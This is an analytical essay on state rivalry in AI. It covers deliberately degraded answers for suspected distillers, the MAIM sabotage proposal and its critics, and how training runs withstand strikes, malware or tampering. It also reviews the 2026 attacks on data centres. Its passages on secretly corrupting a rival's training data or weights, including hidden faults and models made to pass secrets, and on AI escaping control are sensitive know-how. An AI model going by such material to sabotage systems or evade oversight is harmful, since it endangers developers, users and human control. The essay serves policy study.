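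Wrongly suspecting ordinary customers is a bigger problem for the companies. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. Its software correctly flags 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags half a per cent of the rest. It will flag about 21,600 distillers and 49,900 ordinary customers, so about 70 per cent of those who secretly receive worse answers will have done nothing wrong. A planted error could be dangerous for a customer checking a contract or a drug dose, which is a good reason to reserve such errors for confirmed cases, if companies use them at all. The agencies also recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes, since they might otherwise unknowingly test a deliberately weakened model.

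In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, Anthropic estimates that its new defences have so far cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February. Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects, so the estimate may miss campaigns that have become better at hiding. Distillers could also turn to other companies' models or buy more conversation logs.

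Planted errors could also affect Americans who rely on the Chinese models that learn them. The CIA's faulty turbines stayed in the Soviet Union, but several of the accused companies publish their models' weights for anyone to use. AP reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have been gaining users in America, and The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* says dozens of start-ups wrote to the Trump administration in July to argue against broad restrictions on foreign models.

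## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects

Altered answers can damage only what a rival copies. To damage a model that the rival trains for itself, a state would have to interfere with the rival's data, software, chips or buildings. No state is publicly known to have done this to a leading AI developer, but since 2025 strategists have argued over whether states should threaten to do it. Attacks on ordinary data centres by Iranian, Russian and Ukrainian forces in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly computing recovers from damage.

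The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name is based on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrained from attacking because the other could still destroy it in reply.

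### The case for MAIM

The argument begins with fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. A developer could run 10,000 copies of a system that worked at 100 times human pace. Even if research sped up only tenfold, a year would bring a decade of progress, and a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary research. The leader might then learn to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles. If it lost control of its AI instead, its rivals would suffer too, so they have reason to stop the project whether or not it goes to plan.

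The second premise is that rivals can see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can observe and employs people spies can eavesdrop on. The third is that rivals can disable it. No current defence protects a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage an underground one. Finally, a government that expects to lose its project before completion should prefer to negotiate.

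Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on a ladder:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, devices and offices.
2. Secret sabotage that degrades training or makes chips fail more often, and theft of the model's weights.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Attacks on these sites with missiles or bombs.
5. Wider hostilities, such as strikes on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

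The ladder covers both sabotage and overt attack, although people debating MAIM often call all of it sabotage. It includes stealing model weights as well as degrading training. A comment under one critical essay, apparently by one of the proposal's authors, explains that theft, like sabotage, narrows the gap between two states. A follower that mainly fears falling behind could therefore steal the leading model instead of sabotaging the leader's training. But a stolen copy does not help a state that fears its rival will lose control of the original.

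Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to maintain the standoff. They want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences for a similar reason, since a country with good defences might have felt safe enough to strike first.

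### Whether rivals would know when to act

The fear that a state with better AI could dominate its rivals may be exaggerated. Wildeford and Delaney noted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and that progress had come at a manageable pace. They also thought that China could very probably steal a leading model if it wanted to, and that nuclear powers could protect enough of their weapons to retaliate against a state with better AI.

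Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion, in which AI systems automate AI research, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Most leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong to expect it. This is a good reason to watch a rival closely, but leaders would need to be fairly sure of two things before attacking a nuclear power: that its recursion was about to succeed, and that they could not copy the result in time.

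The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could ever be sure how far a rival's AI project has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they had been following Chinese AI for years. Research is also spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and may advance too suddenly for spies to keep up. Spies who can monitor a rival's work can also steal it, so the rival will try to keep them out.

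A government can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress in AI. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new model design that puts China in front. If each government knows that the other may attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

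Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect inspections to reduce the uncertainty, and point out that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Bad intelligence is dangerous in any such race, but a government that has already prepared an attack and promised to carry it out can act on a mistake much faster. Developers who expect sabotage also have more reason to hide their work. Inspections would ease this problem only while they lasted. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran shut inspectors out of most of them.

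Even several months might not be enough time to carry out secret sabotage from scratch. A government would need access to the developer's systems long before anyone crossed a red line, and it would lose a valuable source of research if it used that access for sabotage. A government convinced that a recursion was under way would accept the loss, but one that only suspected it would be tempted to wait and keep copying research.

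### Whether the threat would deter

The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes threats to sabotage a rival's AI as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because in their view it is the state seeking total dominance that is coercing others. They suggest that seeking such dominance could count as an act of war.

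The case for sabotage depends largely on whether the rival project really is a bid for dominance. The chips that train a superintelligence could also train a better programming assistant, and a government whose data centre had just been destroyed would not accept the attacker's claim about what it was for. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI training is now considered normal, while a missile strike on a data centre would be considered outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change, as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may, but a state that acts before then will bear most of the blame.

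The RAND researchers also see a practical flaw. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope. In simple terms, it will carry on if

(1 − p)V − pC > A

where V is what success would be worth, p is the chance that rivals attack and stop the project, C is the further damage an attack would do, and A is the value of whatever slower AI development the rivals would tolerate. Let V be 100 and C be 20. If the rivals demand a complete halt, A is zero, and the state carries on unless it puts the chance of a successful attack above 83 per cent. If they tolerate a slower programme worth 30, a chance of 58 per cent is enough to stop it.

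The objection is therefore strong against a demand for a complete halt but weaker against the actual proposal, which would leave ordinary AI services alone. The formula's result also depends heavily on p, and nobody has good evidence about its value. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to continue, because that government would have to divert money from research to protection and might avoid the riskiest methods.

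It is also difficult to decide what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a single, obvious event, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China should draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as one line and argue that deterrence can work without exact ones. American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. A national blackout would be obvious to everyone, however, whereas a company that gradually hands its research over to AI systems may not know when people stopped directing the work.

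The saboteur also has to fear the victim's response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds. They say it also does not depend on anyone working out who was responsible. This hardly answers the objection that fear of retaliation may stop the saboteur from acting at all.

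Secret sabotage would lower that risk, but it is a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur go unnoticed. But the victim may then mistake the sabotage for bad luck and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps on the ladder to show a rival how worried other states are, which requires the rival to know that somebody caused its trouble. The saboteur could tell the rival privately, but doing so would reveal who was responsible.

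### How well AI training survives damage

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would achieve much, since a developer can rebuild a data centre, train its model somewhere else or spread the work over several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, so how much sabotage would achieve depends on which part of the project the saboteur damages.

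Training is well protected against small faults because they happen constantly. The developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained model with everything needed to resume. When a chip fails, engineers or automatic systems replace it and restart from the last checkpoint. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. More than 90 per cent of the time still went into useful training. Clusters have since grown much larger, and more chips mean more failures, so developers have had to get better at recovering from them.

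A saboteur who only made chips fail more often would gain little. A developer that loses fifteen minutes to a failure every three hours loses about 8 per cent of its time. Doubling the number of failures would raise the loss to 17 per cent and stretch a 90-day run to 99 days. The engineers would also look for the cause.

A saboteur would have to do a different kind of damage to cause larger losses. In this example, a developer needs 100 days to train a model at its main site. It stores copies of its checkpoints elsewhere and has a second site with half as many chips.

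| What happens on day 60 | Delay to the model |
|---|---|
| Malware stops the run, and engineers need three days to remove it | about 3 days |
| Engineers find that someone has been corrupting the run since day 30, and spend a week investigating | 37 days |
| A missile destroys the main site, and training resumes at the second site after ten days | 50 days |
| A missile destroys the main site, there is no second site, and rebuilding takes 18 months | about 18 months |

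The copies of the checkpoints matter as much as the second site. If the missile had also destroyed the only checkpoints, the developer would have had to restart training from the beginning on half the chips, and the delay would have been 170 days instead of 50.

A leader with a six-month advantage would still be ahead after any of the first three events, but 18 months of rebuilding would put it a year behind. The table also understates the harm from losing the main site, because the developer would lose two-thirds of its chips, which it would have used for experiments and its next model.

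A company that lost its largest training site could make up some of the loss as German industry did, by giving up less important uses. AI companies run many of their chips for paying customers. The company could serve those customers more slowly, or with a smaller model, and use the freed chips for training. Not every chip would be suitable, because training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of them. But the company would have more slack than its number of training sites suggests, especially if its government paid for the lost business.

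Chip supply looks more like a bottleneck. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) explains that the United Arab Emirates depends on one American company, Nvidia, for almost all of its access to advanced AI chips. No competitor's chips yet match Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. Production of such chips is concentrated in Taiwan. However, if a factory stopped, developers could still use the chips they already own. A developer that planned to double its stock in a year but received no new chips would still have half the number it wanted. Damage to Taiwan's factories would also hurt most of the world's electronics industry, very likely including the saboteur's own.

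Sabotaging electrical equipment could cause long delays at a single site. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and may need years to deliver one, so losing a few could leave undamaged chips without power. On-site generators can replace some of the lost supply. The loss would be a serious danger to a project with most of its chips at one site, but only a nuisance to a project spread over several sites with separate power supplies.

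### Secret tampering with a model

Sabotage could also degrade a model without stopping its training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that insiders or hackers could tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished model falls short of its developers' expectations. They compare this with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges.

Tampering of this kind involves the same trade-off between secrecy and effect as other sabotage. Developers test their models on thousands of tasks during training, so they would soon notice if a model were worse at everything. They could go back to an earlier checkpoint, as in the second row of the table, or train a small model on the same data to see if the problem recurred. A fault that appeared only in rare circumstances could escape these tests, but the model would still do nearly all its work well, including AI research, so the tampering would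 hardly delay a bid for dominance.

A hidden fault could still be valuable to a state that expected to face the model in war. A rival's armed forces might rely on the model for years before anything triggered the fault. Tampering that made the model serve the intruder instead, for instance by passing on secrets, would be closer to subversion than to sabotage.

Suspicion of further tampering might harm the developer more than the original fault. Engineers who find one corrupted batch of data have to work out what else the intruder touched, and they cannot inspect a model's billions of learned numbers as they would inspect a pump. Computer security specialists call protection against tampering "integrity" and keeping information secret "confidentiality". Protecting integrity mostly involves recording where data came from, comparing copies of files and making sure that no employee can change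 a model alone.

Tampering with a rival's AI is an odd way to address the fear that the rival will lose control of it, because changes that nobody fully understands could make a powerful system less predictable. Stopping the training run would be safer for everyone, but it would also be easier to notice and easier to reverse, since the developer could resume training from a saved checkpoint.

### Data centres under attack in 2026

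In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. These were the first wartime attacks on large commercial data centres. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes the company's report of structural damage, lost power and water damage from fighting the fires. The attacks were overt and hit general cloud services, not a project to train an advanced model.

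The attack seems to have knocked out few computers. According to an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider and described in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, 14 server racks in one of the Emirati buildings were out of action and five more were affected. But water had got in and the cooling had failed. Machine tools in bombed German factories often survived under a ruined roof, whereas servers cannot run for long without cooling.

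AWS divides each region into at least three zones, separate groups of data centres within about 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. This backup failed here because the attacks damaged several sites at once, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and in April it went offline completely when a second zone failed, as Help Net Security reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain, UAE* (2026).

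Repairs have been slow. On 30 April AWS listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September the company said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure in the Middle East* (2026) reports that by late October, more than seven months after the first attack, AWS had not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the Emirates. AWS has promised its next statement on Bahrain in early 2027.

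Most of AWS's customers recovered much sooner. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully restored service. AWS had advised customers to leave after the first attack, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, one UAE cloud data zone after war* (2026). The companies that permanently lost data had no copy elsewhere.

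After such an attack, an AI developer could save its model as easily as Careem saved its records, because a checkpoint is only a set of files. But it could not move a large training run overnight unless it had thousands of suitable chips free at another site.

The war in Ukraine shows the same contrast. Since mid-September 2026 Russian forces have hit a series of Ukrainian data centres, most recently in Dnipro on 2 December. The Russian technology news site CNews repeats the defence ministry's claim that Ukraine's army used them for communications and intelligence. An attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web hosting company MiroHost. A Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine published in translation reports that only about one in twenty customers were affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. NV's *Overnight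 Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment in one of the telecommunications company Datagroup's data centres on 19 October, and that the company said it could not restore the site.

Ukraine responded with drone attacks on Russian data centres. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, attacks in October hit six of the twelve large data centres belonging to Russia's three main technology groups, Yandex, VK and Sberbank. Yandex and Sberbank have acknowledged damage in four regions. The targets included Yandex's largest site, a 63-megawatt complex in the Kaluga region, where the drones' maker claimed to have disabled several modules, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*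 describes the attack there as the second strike in two days.

The attacks interrupted payments, taxi orders and Sberbank's AI model, GigaChat. Some of these services evidently came back fairly soon, since LB.ua writes that Yandex's users could not pay or transfer money "for a certain time". LB.ua expects repairs to the buildings to take months, partly because sanctions make chips slower to obtain and several times more expensive. As a Ukrainian outlet, it has some reason to stress the damage, but AWS has needed even longer for repairs without any sanctions.

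Russian companies had little spare computing capacity. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) cites industry estimates that customers already occupied nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud capacity, and that Moscow's data centres had only about 50 megawatts of unused space, less than the Kaluga site alone was designed to use. Because so little capacity was idle, Ukraine did not need to destroy half of Russia's computing to cause a shortage. Vladimir Putin has since ordered private data centres to keep 10 per cent of their capacity available for services the government chooses, and companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

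These attacks show that bombing can close a data centre for much longer than the six weeks it took to repair the Norwegian heavy water plant, and that how much this matters to users depends on spare capacity elsewhere. They do not show what would happen to a large training project. Drones and missiles caused all the lasting damage, so the attacks are no evidence that secret sabotage, which a nuclear power would find easier to tolerate, could do as much.

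### Resilience in place of threats

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would prefer to make attacks less rewarding. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' military uses of AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AGI race goes and to keep American leaders' options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

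Resilience discourages sabotage by reducing what the saboteur can gain. If the second site in the earlier example had been as large as the first, the missile would have delayed the model by 10 days instead of 50. Until they were needed, the extra chips could serve customers. Spare sites and stored copies also protect against fires, power cuts and ordinary mistakes, so companies have reasons of their own to pay for some of them.

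This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily protected race would cause panic, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. If they are right, the possibility of theft makes the race less dangerous, and a leader that made its weights impossible to steal would give its rivals less reason to wait.

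Their warning applies more to a secret bunker than to spare capacity for cloud services, but since the attacks of 2026 even a bunker is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance. The United Arab Emirates is considering whether to spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that officials there have also hinted at building underground. The threat of Iranian drones is enough to explain both ideas. If an American or Chinese company did the same, a rival could not easily tell whether it was preparing for a recursion or taking ordinary precautions against attack.

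Resilience protects a country's own AI industry but does not slow a rival's. If a rival's AI did produce weapons that nobody could counter, the United States would survive the transition but lose afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller propose developing countermeasures as threats appear, which assumes that the threats will appear slowly enough. Countermeasures against a rival's armed forces would also be little help if the rival had lost control of its own AI.
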